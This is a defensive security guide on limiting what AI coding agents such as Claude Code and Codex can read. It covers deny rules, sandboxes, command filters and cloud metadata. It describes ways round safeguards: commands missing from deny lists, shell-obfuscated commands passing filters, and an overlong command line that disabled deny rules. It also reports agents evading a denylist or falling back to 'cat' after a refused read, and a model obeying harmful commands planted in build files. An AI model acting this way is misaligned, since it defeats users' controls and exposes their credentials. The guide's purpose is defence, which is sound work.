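- Before version 2.1.224, a trailing slash weakened a sandbox entry. A command could still read files under `~/.aws/` although Dana had denied it in that form.

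A `Read` deny rule also stops the Edit and Write tools from changing the file or creating one at that path. It doesn't stop the notebook editing tool, so blocking that tool requires a separate `Edit` deny rule.

### When an allow entry and a deny entry overlap

Suppose Dana denies reads of `/home/dana` but allows reads of `/home/dana/shop`. Both rules cover `/home/dana/shop/cart.js`, and Claude Code's permission rules and its sandbox resolve the conflict in opposite ways.

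| Entries | File requested | Permission rules | Sandbox read rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny `~`, allow `~/shop` | `~/shop/cart.js` | Refuse | Allow |
| Allow `~/shop`, deny `~/shop/.env` | `~/shop/.env` | Refuse | Refuse |

In the permission rules, any matching deny rule wins. In the sandbox, the entry with the narrower path wins, and `/home/dana/shop` is narrower than `/home/dana`. The two systems give the same result in the second row because the deny entry there is also the narrower entry.

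Dana can read one deny rule in the permission settings and know that no allow rule weakens it, but can't use these rules to block the home directory while allowing the project inside it. The sandbox can express that policy easily. However, a narrower exception can override a denial in the sandbox, so Dana has to read the whole list to know what it protects.

Combining the two can block more than Dana intended. Claude Code copies `Read` deny rules into the sandbox's `denyRead` list but doesn't copy `Read` allow rules into `allowRead`, the list of exceptions. If Dana writes the first pair in the table as permission rules, neither the file tools nor sandboxed commands can read the shop. Dana should instead put the broad denial in the sandbox's `denyRead` list, use the setting for outside reads to limit the file tools, and keep deny rules for specific secrets.

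The sandbox's rule has also changed. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* said that `allowRead` takes precedence over `denyRead`, without mentioning narrower paths. The programming blog Arrange Act Assert warns that reopening a project with `allowRead` makes `.env` readable again. Under the current rule, a separate entry for `.env` keeps it blocked. On macOS before version 2.1.236, however, a broad `allowRead` entry reopened files matched by a `denyRead` wildcard, so the blog's warning may still apply to older installations.

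Codex also follows the narrower-path rule. An example in *linux sandbox*, a document from its source code, makes `/repo` writable, denies all access to `/repo/a`, and makes `/repo/a/b` writable again. Someone who moves from Claude Code's permission rules to Codex and expects every denial to be final could accidentally leave `/repo/a/b` open.

### Why deny entries can come from any settings file

Claude Code may load settings from the organisation, the command line, the user, the project and a local file for one person's use in that project. For most settings, the value from the highest-ranking source replaces the others. Claude Code merges permission rules and sandbox path lists instead, so entries from every source apply.

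Claude Code can safely accept deny rules from any source and in any order. The agent can access only the files that the allow rules permit and the deny rules don't forbid, so adding a deny rule can never give it access to more files. At worst, a hostile repository could use a deny rule to stop the agent from reading a file it needs.

Adding a file to *A* can make the set larger, so Claude Code applies a project's allow rules only after the user agrees to trust the folder. The project's deny rules don't need that approval. An exception with an exclamation mark removes files from *D*, which would break the argument if it worked across settings files. Claude Code lets an exception modify only rules from the same source, so a repository can't cancel Dana's `.env` rule with `Read(!.env)`.

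The argument only partly applies to the sandbox, where a narrower `allowRead` entry can override a broader denial. If Dana's own settings deny access to the home directory, a repository's settings could still make `~/.aws` readable by adding it to `allowRead`, because Claude Code merges the lists. Dana can prevent this with `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, which makes Claude Code ignore `allowRead` entries from the repository. An organisation can instead use `allowManagedReadPathsOnly`, which makes Claude Code accept `allowRead` entries only from the organisation's own settings.

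A mod, which is a plugin that runs its own code inside Claude Code, can also approve a call that a deny rule blocks. According to Anthropic, this is possible by default only if the machine has no managed settings and the user hasn't signed in with a Team or Enterprise account. Many individual developers meet both conditions, so Dana should treat a mod as a program with full access.

### Ignore files and deny-read settings in other agents

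Several agents read an ignore file, a list in the project of patterns for files the agent should leave alone. Cursor's is `.cursorignore` and Gemini CLI's is `.geminiignore`. An ignore file is easy to share because it is stored in the repository. People can easily mistake it for a stronger control, but Cursor enforces its exclusions only on a best-effort basis.

Claude Code has no dedicated ignore file. A `.claudeignore` in the project has no effect, and its entries belong in `Read` deny rules instead. A project's `.gitignore` doesn't protect files from Claude Code either. By default, it only removes them from the suggestions that appear when the user types `@` to attach a file. Most projects list `.env` in `.gitignore` to keep it out of commits, so a developer could wrongly assume that the agent ignores it too.

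Codex has a separate access level, `deny`, for files that commands may not read. In OpenAI's example, the project is writable, but the rule `"**/*.env" = "deny"` blocks access to `.env` files. Vaughan's April 2026 article uses `none` instead of `deny` and an older name for the workspace, so it's worth checking older profiles against the installed version before copying them.

Companies can also impose a deny-read list on Codex that developers can't weaken. Vaughan explains that when such a list is present, Codex permits only the sandbox modes that can enforce it, so a developer who selects full access doesn't get it. Otherwise, developers could bypass the list by turning off the program that applies it.

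### Whether the agent can still see the names

Blocking reads of a file doesn't necessarily hide its name. Linux stores names in the directory, so a program can list `~/shop` and see `.env` without opening the file.

Claude Code's own tools leave denied files out of file discovery and search results. Since version 2.1.290, if Dana attaches a directory with `@`, the listing sent to the model also omits any names that a deny rule matches. But the output of a shell command such as `ls -a` will normally include `.env` even if a rule denies that file, because the command refers to the directory, not the file, so the rule doesn't match.

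Letting the agent see a denied file's name does no harm for most entries on Dana's list, because anyone would guess that a developer has a `.env` file. It can even help, since an agent that knows the file exists can ask Dana to add a setting to it. But some names are sensitive, such as a client's name in the title of a contract or the name of an unannounced product. Dana should keep those files in a directory with a neutral name and deny the whole directory. If the sandbox blocks reading the directory, a command can see that the directory exists but can't list its contents.

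### How much a list leaves out

Vaughan's article on Codex is a useful test of the enumeration gap because it deals with exactly this problem. It names `.env` files, SSH keys, cloud credentials, shell profiles and shell history as places where an agent could find secrets. Its complete "hardened" configuration then denies ten paths and patterns:

- in the home directory, `.ssh`, `.aws`, `.config/gh` and `.gnupg`
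- in the project, `*.env`, `.env.*`, `*.pem`, `*.key`, `secrets.*` and `.secrets`

The configuration's deny entries don't cover shell history or shell profiles, although the article had just named both. They also omit `~/.npmrc`, `~/.git-credentials`, `~/.kube` and all browser profiles. The configuration selects a sandbox mode in which commands can read everything outside the project that no entry denies, so all of these remain readable.

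The same article lists eight entries for companies to impose on all their developers. The list includes `*.env` but not `.env.*`, so a developer who relied on it would leave `.env.production` exposed. Anthropic's sample settings include `.env.*`, but their only other file entries are `.env` and `secrets/**`, and all three are in the project. Three lists are a tiny sample and don't measure how many secrets are on a typical machine, but they show that people who understand the problem still leave out well-known locations.

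A longer deny list helps only with files whose names are predictable. Vaughan points out that the rules match paths, not contents, so they don't protect a credential in `config.yaml` unless somebody adds that file. They also don't cover copies stored elsewhere. If Dana ever committed `.env`, the old version remains in the project's Git history, and a rule for `.env` doesn't stop Git from printing it.

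Dana can measure the gap on this machine with a secret scanner, such as Gitleaks or TruffleHog, which searches files for strings in the format of known keys and tokens. If the scanner finds secrets in *n* files and the deny list covers *m* of them, the measured gap is (*n* − *m*) / *n*. With 12 files found and 9 covered, it is 25%. The true number of uncovered files may be higher, because a scanner can't reliably recognise an ordinary password. The scanner may also report harmless test values, which Dana should remove from the count.

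Dana should run the scanner in a separate terminal rather than through the agent, because the results may include the secrets. The scan should cover the workspace first, because the allowlist offers no protection there.

### Applying the rules to Dana's machine

This is the core of Dana's list, for the user settings file:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Read(*.env)",
      "Read(.env*)",
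      "Read(!.env.example)",
      "Read(~/shop/.env)",
      "Read(~/.ssh/**)",
      "Read(~/.aws/**)",
      "Read(~/.npmrc)",
      "Read(~/.git-credentials)",
      "Read(~/.bash_history)",
      "Edit(~/.bashrc)",
      "Edit(~/.claude/settings.json)",
      "Edit(**/.git/hooks/**)",
      "Edit(**/.husky/**)"
    ]
  }
}
```

The other entries from the two tables follow the same forms. `~/shop/.env` is also listed by its full path so the rule still applies when Dana starts the agent in a subdirectory. Exact paths also avoid most of the differences in how Linux sandboxes handle wildcards.

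The next table compares this list with Dana's allowlist. It assumes that Dana starts the agent in `~/shop`, that each list applies to both the file tools and shell commands, and that the program resolves links before checking.

| Target | Deny list alone | Allowlist alone |
|---|---|---|
| `~/shop/.env` | Blocks it | Lets the agent read it |
| `~/shop/docs/key` | Blocks it through the `~/.ssh` rule | Blocks it |
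| `~/shop-backup` | Lets the agent read it | Blocks it |
| `~/.aws/credentials` | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| `~/notes/deploy.txt` | Lets the agent read it | Blocks it |
| The token in `fixtures.json` | Lets the agent read it | Lets the agent read it |
| The metadata service | Does not cover it | Does not cover it |

The deny list blocks three of the seven targets, the allowlist blocks four, and together they block five. The deny list adds only `.env`, but it would also keep the SSH key and the cloud credentials blocked if Dana widened the allowlist.

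The deny list doesn't cover the copied key in `deploy.txt` because nothing in the filename suggests a key. Dana could add the path now, but anyone who knows about the copy can delete the copy instead.

Neither list protects the pasted token. Denying access to `fixtures.json` would break the tests, and the agent needs the file to work on them. Dana should revoke the token, which also makes the copies in Git's history useless, and replace it in the file with a fake value.

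## Forbidding commands instead of files

Dana's deny rules name files, but many users instead try to protect a file by forbidding the commands that read it. The developers of one open-source project gave Claude Code six rules that block `cat`, `head`, `tail`, `less`, `more` and `grep` whenever `.env` appears later in the command. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) uses this list to introduce the problem that other commands can read the same file. `cp` can copy a file to the screen and `diff` can print its lines, but the list includes neither. Claude Code normally runs `diff` without asking, because Anthropic counts it as a read-only command.

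The six rules also have no effect on Claude Code's Read tool or on `npm test`, which may load `.env`.

### One effect, many commands

A path rule specifies the files Dana wants to protect. If Dana forbids a command instead, the agent can still reach those files through any other program that can open them.

Chen and Lin define this difference exactly. A deny rule is a test on text: given a command's name and arguments, it returns yes or no before the command runs. An operation is a change in the state of the machine, such as the contents of `.env` appearing on the screen, and it depends on what the command does when it runs. For a deny list *L* and an operation *o*:

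- *L* fully blocks *o* if it stops every command that can perform *o*.
- *L* incompletely blocks *o* if it stops at least one command that can perform *o* and misses at least one other.

If no rule in *L* affects an operation, that operation doesn't count, because the list's author presumably didn't mean to block it. The failure rate for an operation *o* is the number of lists that block it incompletely, divided by the number that block it at all.

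### What 1,709 lists left out

Chen and Lin collected 1,709 command deny lists from projects on GitHub, with 13,332 rules in total, or about eight per list. Of these lists, 1,000 were for Claude Code, randomly sampled from 24,453 projects. Another 573 were for the open-source agent OpenCode and 136 were for Codex.

To find commands that the lists missed, they built a program called ShellSieve, which works in four steps:

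1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads a command's manual and help text. It also gets the command's entry, if there is one, in GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ordinary Unix programs that attackers can misuse. It then proposes arguments with which the command might perform a given operation without help from another command.
2. ShellSieve runs the proposal in a sandbox and checks the effect. To test reading, it puts a random token in a file, and the proposal passes only if the token appears in the output.
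3. If the proposal fails, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times.
4. ShellSieve does the same for the commands in each deny list to establish which operations the list blocks. It then looks for unlisted commands that perform the same operations.

ShellSieve ran every command it counted, so a mistake by the model could make it miss a command but not invent one. Its figures are therefore a lower bound for the machine it tested.

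For each of the seven file operations in the study, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that tried to block it missed at least one command. The table shows how many commands an author would have to add to block each operation fully.

| Operation | Average number to add | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 217 | 200–222 |
| Create a file | 98 | 63–180 |
| Write to a file | 97 | 5–106 |
| Delete a file | 54 | 38–58 |
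| Copy a file | 39 | 27–40 |
| Change the owner or group | 11 | 7–12 |
| Change the permission bits | 3 | 1–13 |

Few programs change a file's permission bits, so a careful author could list them all. But a great many programs read files, and reading is what Dana most wants to prevent.

Lists from popular projects (those with at least 1,000 GitHub stars) had the lowest failure rate for four of the seven operations, but there were only 11 such lists. The failure rate was above 44% in every group, whether Chen and Lin sorted the lists by popularity or by agent.

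### Why authors miss commands

Chen and Lin tested three possible causes, the first being that list authors don't know the missing commands. Using Debian's statistics on how many people install each program, they found that less popular commands were more likely to get past a list. The pattern was clear for reading, writing and creating files but almost absent for deletion. It is consistent with authors not knowing the commands, but it would also appear if they knew the obscure ones and didn't bother to list them.

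The second is that list authors deliberately leave out multi-purpose commands because the agent needs them for harmless work. Commands that could perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one. Chen and Lin count this as confirmation. However, a command with several uses is relevant to more lists, so it would get past more of them even if nobody had left it out on purpose. The comparison also covers only 144 commands, fewer than the 200 or more that the study counts for reading alone, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

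Chen and Lin rejected the third explanation, that the missing commands have hidden capabilities. They checked each command against the tldr pages, which are short, volunteer-written summaries of common uses. Of the commands whose page mentioned the operation, 40.1% were confirmed to bypass a list, compared with 5.7% of the rest. List writers evidently miss many commands whose abilities are easy to look up. But the second group may be much larger, so it could still account for many of the gaps despite its lower rate.

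Vendors' own lists have gaps too. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code, such as Python and Bash. The classifier must check these programs even if a user's rule allows them. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted AWK, a text-processing language that comes with every Unix system and can start other programs. They reported the gap to Anthropic.

### How to read the failure rates

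The study counts a deny list as a failure if it misses even one way of reading `.env`, no matter how many others it stops. This is reasonable if the threat is an attacker, who needs only one command and can often read the deny list in the project's public repository. An attacker could also afford the same search, since the whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model use. The risk of an agent reading the file by mistake depends on how often it happens to choose a command that the list misses, which the study doesn't measure.

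Chen and Lin also inferred each author's aim from the rules. Someone who forbids `rm -rf` may want to prevent large accidents, not every deletion. They tested the deny lists alone, but an agent program may still ask the user about a command that no rule covers.

All the tests ran on one Debian 13.5 image. A developer's machine with more software would probably have more ways to read a file, and a minimal container would probably have fewer. The study left out network operations, such as sending a file to a server, because testing them would have required simulated servers.

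### The text checked and the command run

Even a complete list of forbidden programs can fail, because the shell changes a command before running it. It removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values, and runs commands nested inside other commands. A filter that compares the original text with the list may therefore miss a program whose name appears only after these changes.

Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, published on 30 June 2026, tested eleven popular open-source agents for this weakness. The researchers took each agent's filter from its source code and gave it forbidden commands disguised in five ways. Three relied on the shell's treatment of quotation marks, variables and nested commands. The fourth hid the command in encoded text, and the fifth used an ordinary program with a destructive option, the problem Chen and Lin studied.

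Adversa AI concluded that ten of the eleven agents left a way through to the shell, but the reasons differed.

| Design | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compares patterns with the raw text | Hermes, OpenCode, Goose | Hermes failed on all five kinds; 16 of 16 test commands passed OpenCode's filter and 22 of 23 passed Goose's |
| Splits the text into words first | Cline's optional filter, Roo Code | 2 of 13 passed Cline's filter and 4 of 18 passed Roo Code's |
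| Has no filter and relies on the user's approval | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | An option for automatic execution removes the only check |
| Runs commands in a container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | The container protected the host, but a documented local mode runs commands without it |

Only the five agents in the first two rows had a filter that checked text that could differ from what the shell ran. The other five had no such filter or relied on a container.

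Cline's filter let 2 of the 13 commands through when it used both an allowlist and a deny list, and 8 when it used only the deny list. This is a small test of one product, but the result is consistent with the general argument for refusing anything not on an allowlist.

An attack on a real user would succeed only if the filter were weak, the agent proposed the harmful command, and the agent could run commands without asking for approval, as many can on build servers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model in the live tests, refused direct requests to run harmful commands but often complied when the same commands appeared in a project's build file or in documentation from a tool.

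### What Continue does differently

The eleventh agent, Continue, examines a command in five steps:

1. It splits the command into words as the shell would, so misplaced quotation marks no longer hide a program's name.
2. It looks for variables and, if it finds any, requires the user's permission.
3. It checks nested commands separately and never treats the whole command as safer than the part inside it.
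4. It requires permission if one command sends its output to a shell or another program that can run code.
5. It compares the result with a list of destructive commands that no user setting can permit.

Continue's filter let none of Adversa AI's 21 disguised commands run without permission. The main difference is that it asks for permission when it can't determine what the shell will run, whereas a plain deny list permits any command that doesn't match an entry.

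Adversa AI calls this design sound but says it still has gaps for some commands nested inside quoted text and for the many ordinary programs that become destructive with a particular option. Continue's list of destructive commands doesn't protect `.env` either, since the examples Adversa AI gives are of wiping disks, deleting system directories and loosening permissions.

Asking also has a downside, since Continue asks about harmless commands that mention `$HOME` or put today's date in a directory name. Its command-line version has an `--auto` option that turns off these questions. With that option, 18 of 24 test commands ran or would have run, and the fixed list still blocked the other six.

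Information Security Buzz reported in 2025 that the security company Backslash had found four ways around Cursor's command deny list, and that Cursor would withdraw the list in version 1.3. Allowlists of commands have the same difficulty when they depend on text. Before version 1.3, a command permitted by Cursor's allowlist could contain a forbidden one, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-54131 Detail*. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how Claude Code's check for read-only commands parsed shell text incorrectly until version 1.0.93. An allowlist is still safer than a deny list against unfamiliar programs, but only if the agent program correctly identifies every program in the command.

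### Deny rules that lapsed on long commands

The shell lets a user join several commands in one line. In April 2026, Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* reported that Claude Code stopped checking its deny rules when a line contained more than 50 of these subcommands. In its test, a deny rule blocked the download program `curl` when it was the only command. When 50 commands that did nothing came before `curl`, Claude Code instead asked whether to proceed. The prompt described the subcommands as "too many to safety-check individually" but didn't mention that a deny rule covered one of them.

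Anthropic had introduced the limit because checking each part of a very long line froze the interface. According to a comment in the code, people don't write commands that long, and asking the user was a safe default. But an agent can easily produce such a line, especially if a project's instructions contain a long series of build steps. A prompt is also weaker than the refusal the user had configured, and Adversa AI warned that unattended runs might approve the command automatically.

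Adversa AI blames the cost of model tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. That explanation is doubtful, since comparing a command with a deny rule needs no model, and Adversa AI says in the same article that the comparison takes little computation. Adversa AI recommends checking every subcommand against the deny rules first and limiting only the slower analysis. Anthropic had already written a newer parser that checked deny rules first, but it wasn't active in the public version.

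Adversa AI's update of 4 April says that Anthropic had "seemingly" fixed the fault in version 2.1.90, released three days earlier. The evidence that this version contains the fix is weak. The release notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90*, mention a repair to deny rules after a parsing failure, but list it under the tool for PowerShell, Microsoft's shell, rather than under Bash.

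Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists further fixes to Bash deny rules that month. Before version 2.1.98, Claude Code asked for permission to run some commands that combined `cd` with others, when it should have refused them. Version 2.1.113 made deny rules recognise a command started through a helper program such as `env` or `sudo`. Users who rely on these rules should therefore have version 2.1.113 or later.

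According to Anthropic's current documentation, a deny rule applies if any subcommand matches it, even one nested inside another. Commands longer than 10,000 characters always trigger a permission prompt, because they are too long for Claude Code to analyse.

### What command rules are good for

Anthropic has never presented these rules as protection from a determined attacker. In a reply to a bug report, quoted in *The Receipt Was Lying* (Rowan, 2026), Anthropic called deny rules "a convenience mechanism to constrain well-intentioned agent actions." The current documentation says a rule covers the form of a command Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program."

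Forbidding commands is a reasonable way to catch an agent's mistakes. A confused agent that tries to push code will probably write `git push`, and one line in a settings file stops it. The rule takes seconds to write and gives the agent a clear refusal. A path rule could hardly do this, because `git push` and the harmless `git status` both read the project's `.git` directory.

Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide for an open-source project, denies `curl`, `wget` and several cloud tools but calls the rules advisory, "a friction layer" that catches careless attempts. It relies on a list of permitted network addresses to stop data from leaving the machine.

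The defence holds only if the rules reliably stop mistakes, and Rowan complained that they didn't. A rule against `git clean`, which deletes files that Git isn't tracking, failed when the agent put two harmless Git commands before it on the same line. Agents often join commands this way, so the failure could happen without an attacker. Current versions of Claude Code should catch this case. Apache Magpie still warns that Claude Code checks only the first command, which contradicts Anthropic's documentation.

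A similar accident happened in Cursor in 2025. In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user reports forbidding `npm` to stop the agent from starting a server. The agent set a variable at the start of the command, so the rule no longer matched. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's deny rules ignore such variables and still match the command.

A refusal can also lead an agent to try another command. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that used `cat` after the read tool refused a file. An agent that can't use `cat` may try `cp` or a short Python script without intending to evade the rule. Command rules therefore work better for actions with one usual command, such as `git push`, than for reading a file.

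A rule can also miss a command that is written differently but does the same thing. For example, `Bash(git push *)` doesn't match `git -C . push`. Rules that depend on a command's arguments are particularly fragile. A rule meant to limit `curl` to GitHub's address fails to match if an option comes before the address or the address begins with `https` instead of `http`. An allow rule that fails to match only causes an unnecessary prompt, but a deny rule that fails to match lets the command through to the other rules.

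### What carries over to lists of paths

Chen and Lin didn't test path rules, so their failure rates don't apply to Dana's list. Lists of paths have gaps too, and Dana could forget `~/.git-credentials` as easily as another developer could forget `diff`.

A deny list needs far more rules to protect a file by command than by path. Stopping programs from reading `.env` by name would take hundreds of command rules, and installing new software could make that list incomplete. One path rule can cover the file whichever program opens it, if something checks the path when the file is opened. A path rule can miss the file under another name, but this is a smaller problem because resolving links handles most of those names.

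Path rules lose this advantage when Claude Code runs without its sandbox, because it then has to judge a shell command by its text. The table compares the six command rules with one path rule in Dana's workspace, where the tests load `.env`.

| Action | Six command rules | `Read(.env)`, sandbox off | `Read(.env)`, sandbox on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Read tool opens `.env` | Allow it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
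| `cat .env` | Block it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| `grep -r PASSWORD .` | Allow it | Allows it | Keeps `.env` unreadable |
| `npm test` | Allow it | Allows it | Keeps `.env` unreadable |

Neither the recursive search nor the test command names `.env`, so only the sandbox can apply the path rule to them.

Command rules can also block too much. The pattern `cat *.env*` matches `cat .env.example`, which reads the harmless template that Dana's path rules exempt, and any other `cat` command containing `.env`. Dana should therefore use path rules for the credentials and keep a few command rules for actions such as `git push` and `git clean`.

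## Cloud metadata and credentials in environment variables

Path rules can't protect a secret that the agent gets without opening a file. On Dana's machine, the agent may get secrets this way from the metadata service, the last of Dana's seven targets, which answers requests over the network. It may also get them from environment variables, the named values that a process receives when it starts, which are already in the memory of every command that inherits them. A deny rule for `~/.aws/credentials` blocks neither source, even if both give access to the same Amazon account as that file.

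### What the metadata service hands out

Programs on a cloud machine often need other cloud services, for example to save a file in online storage. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), the machine's owner can attach a role to it, which is a set of permissions, so that nobody has to keep a permanent key on the disk. A program then gets temporary credentials for that role from the metadata service.

On AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure, the metadata service's address is 169.254.169.254. This is a link-local address, so only software on the machine can use it, but it doesn't restrict which software. Microsoft's *Azure Instance Metadata Service* describes the service as "unauthenticated and open to all processes on the VM" (virtual machine). Permission bits stop other accounts from reading Dana's files, but the metadata service doesn't check which account a request comes from.

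The service also returns user data, which is text the owner supplied for the machine, often a startup script. If somebody put a password in that script, any process can read it from the service. Google Cloud's *About VM metadata* similarly warns about private keys and other custom values, and tells customers to sandbox any process that shouldn't have access.

### The two versions on AWS

A program can read data from version 1 of the AWS metadata service by sending a GET request, the kind a browser uses to load a page. The request needs no password or special header (a labelled line sent with a web request).

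Version 2, known as IMDSv2, adds a session. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* describes the exchange:

1. The program sends a PUT request, a less common kind, with a header stating how long the session should last. The maximum is six hours.
2. The service returns a secret token, unless the request has an `X-Forwarded-For` header, which many proxies add when they relay somebody else's request.
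3. The program sends a GET request for the data it wants, with the token in a header.
4. The service checks the token and returns the data.

The reply in step 2 has a hop limit of 1 by default. Each device that forwards the reply subtracts one from the limit and discards the reply if the limit reaches zero, so the token can't leave the machine through a misconfigured router.

Google and Azure require a fixed header instead of a session token.

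| Service | What a request needs | Addresses and names |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, version 1 | Nothing extra | `169.254.169.254`, `fd00:ec2::254` |
| AWS, IMDSv2 | A session token | The same |
| Google Cloud | `Metadata-Flavor: Google` | `169.254.169.254`, `fd20:ce::254`, `metadata.google.internal`, `metadata.goog` |
| Azure | `Metadata: true`, and no `X-Forwarded-For` | `169.254.169.254` |

Containers may get their credentials from other addresses. Amazon's container service, ECS, uses 169.254.170.2, and the Pod Identity feature of its Kubernetes service, EKS, uses 169.254.170.23. *Occasionally receiving errored request from Managed Identity end points to receive token* (Keene, 2025) reports addresses from 169.254.129.2 to 169.254.129.4 on Azure App Service, which runs web applications.

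### The Capital One breach

The standard example of metadata theft is the 2019 breach of Capital One, a US bank. On 22 and 23 March, an intruder copied personal information about roughly 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The bank discovered the theft on 19 July, two days after an outside researcher reported a configuration vulnerability to it. According to Capital One, the data included about 140,000 Social Security numbers, 1 million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers and 80,000 bank account numbers. In 2021 the bank found another 4,700 affected Social Security numbers.

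Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) explains the method, citing a source with direct knowledge of the investigation. Capital One ran an open-source web application firewall, a program that filters requests to a website, on AWS. A configuration mistake let the intruder make the firewall relay requests to the metadata service. This is a server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an outsider gets a server to send a request the outsider couldn't send directly. The service returned the credentials of the firewall's role, which could list and read every file in the bank's storage, far more access than a firewall should need.

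Amazon told Krebs that the misconfigured firewall, not the metadata service, had caused the breach. Evan Johnson, a security manager at Cloudflare, argued that AWS had left a well-known problem unsolved and should require extra identifying information in each request, as Google already did.

Capital One made both mistakes, but many other organisations were also exposed. According to the appeals court opinion in *USA V. THOMPSON, No. 22-30179 (9th Cir. 2025)* (Justia, 2025), the intruder, a former Amazon engineer, scanned millions of AWS addresses for vulnerable systems. She obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and took data from at least 30. When so many customers have exploitable systems, a safer default can prevent more harm than advice to configure firewalls carefully. The US bank regulator, the OCC (2020), still imposed an $80 million penalty on Capital One, citing poor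 risk assessment before its move to the cloud.

AWS released IMDSv2 in November 2019, four months after the bank announced the breach. AWS chose PUT because it found that misconfigured firewalls rarely forward PUT requests. It also considered a session stronger than a fixed header, since many SSRF flaws let the attacker add headers. AWS says the design protects against the "vast majority" of real SSRF flaws, but gives no figures.

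Version 1 remained available. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) announced that machine types released from mid-2024 would accept only IMDSv2 by default. Customers can make IMDSv2 the default for a whole account, but AWS notes that this doesn't change existing machines. If Dana has rented the same machine for years, it may still accept version 1.

### Why IMDSv2 does not stop a local agent

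IMDSv2 protects against an outsider who controls only part of a request. But a shell command on Dana's machine can request a session token and use it to read the metadata, just as a legitimate program would. AWS's documentation shows how to do this with two calls to `curl`.

Requiring IMDSv2 still helps with an agent's built-in web tool if that tool can send only GET requests. It may also help if Dana runs the agent in a container. AWS counts the step into the container as an extra hop, so with a hop limit of 1, the token may never reach the agent.

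That protection depends on the hop limit, which administrators often have reason to change. AWS's *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance* suggests a limit of 2 where containers have trouble reaching the metadata service. According to AWS's *IMDSv2*, machines started from the standard Amazon Linux 2023 image already have a limit of 2. Dana should check the limit before relying on the protection.

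### Why denying one address leaves gaps

Blocking 169.254.169.254 by name is a deny list with one entry, so it leaves every unlisted address reachable. AWS's *IPv6 endpoints are now available for the Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service* (2021) announced a second address, in IPv6 format, in August 2021, which a list written that July could not have included. The container addresses need entries too, and Azure machines can reach other services on their host. CyberCX, a security consultancy, describes one on port 32526 that Microsoft's public documentation doesn't mention.

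Host names cause a problem similar to the one symbolic links cause. Anyone who owns a domain can make a name in it resolve to 169.254.169.254, and a filter that checks only names won't detect that address. The program must resolve the name, check the resulting address, and connect to that same address, because a second lookup could return a different one, just as a symbolic link can change between check and use.

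If a web tool checks only the first address, a page on a permitted site can also redirect it to the metadata service. The tool has to check every address in the redirect chain.

A proxy on another machine adds a further risk, because a link-local address refers to whichever machine opens the connection. If Dana's agent sends a request for 169.254.169.254 through a company proxy in the cloud, a poorly configured proxy could return the credentials for the proxy's own role. Capital One's firewall failed in much the same way.

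An allowlist of outbound hosts avoids most of this work. If Dana's commands are allowed to reach only the npm package registry, they can't reach any of these addresses, including ones Dana doesn't know about. But an allowlist that checks only hostnames still needs the address check, since an allowed name could resolve to a local address.

### How Claude Code's sandbox checks host names

Sandboxed commands in Claude Code can reach the network only through a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the requested host name against the allowed and denied domains. If the name is allowed, the proxy resolves it and refuses the connection if it resolves only to local addresses. Anthropic counts 169.254.169.254 and addresses assigned to the user's own machine as local. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to.

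The check has several documented exceptions:

| Connection | What happens |
|---|---|
| To an IP address instead of a name | The allowed domains and the permission mode decide |
| Through a company's upstream proxy | Claude Code checks the name against its lists, but the other proxy resolves it |
| Through a custom proxy on the same machine | That proxy does all the filtering |
| To a name whose local address the user has allowed | The proxy connects |

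The exception for IP addresses matters most for Dana, because programs normally contact the metadata service by address. In most modes, Claude Code doesn't connect to an unlisted address without approval. In `bypassPermissions` mode, it permits connections to unlisted hosts unless Dana sets `strictAllowlist` or an organisation locks the list. An entry in `deniedDomains` applies in every mode, so Dana should add `169.254.169.254` there as well as turning on `strictAllowlist`.

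Amazon's IPv6 metadata address needs its own entry, `[fd00:ec2::254]`, with the brackets. The address is in a private-network range rather than the link-local range, and Claude Code's proxy connects to allowed names that resolve to private IPv4 ranges such as 10.0.0.0/8. Anthropic doesn't state how the check treats the private IPv6 range, so Dana shouldn't assume that it covers this address.

These controls apply only to sandboxed commands. Commands that run outside the sandbox, local MCP servers, and hooks can all contact the metadata service directly. Claude Code's WebFetch tool follows its own permission rules and ignores `allowedDomains`.

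### Removing the role or turning off the service

If the shop's tests never use Amazon's services, Dana can remove the machine's role instead of depending on filters. The metadata service then has no role credentials to return, whatever address or proxy a request uses. User data remains readable, so Dana should also delete any secrets from it.

If nothing on the machine needs metadata, Dana can turn the service off, working from another computer that has the right permissions:

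`aws ec2 modify-instance-metadata-options --instance-id <id> --http-endpoint disabled`

This stops every program on the machine from using it, including any monitoring or backup tool that relies on the role. Dana should look for such programs first.

If one of them needs the role, a local firewall can limit which processes reach the address, as Microsoft recommends for Azure. On Linux, such rules commonly identify a process by its user ID. Dana's agent and Dana's own tools share an ID, so the agent would need a separate account. The role should also have only the permissions that the remaining program uses. The credentials from Capital One's firewall would have been much less useful to the attacker if they had not given access to the bank's stored files.

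### Credentials in environment variables

Many tools take their credentials from environment variables, such as `GITHUB_TOKEN` or `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`. A child process normally inherits a copy of its parent's variables. If a developer sets `GITHUB_TOKEN` in a terminal and starts the agent there, a test runner launched by the agent gets the token, and every package the runner loads can read it. A script can print all its variables with one short command, and a test framework may write them to a log after a crash.

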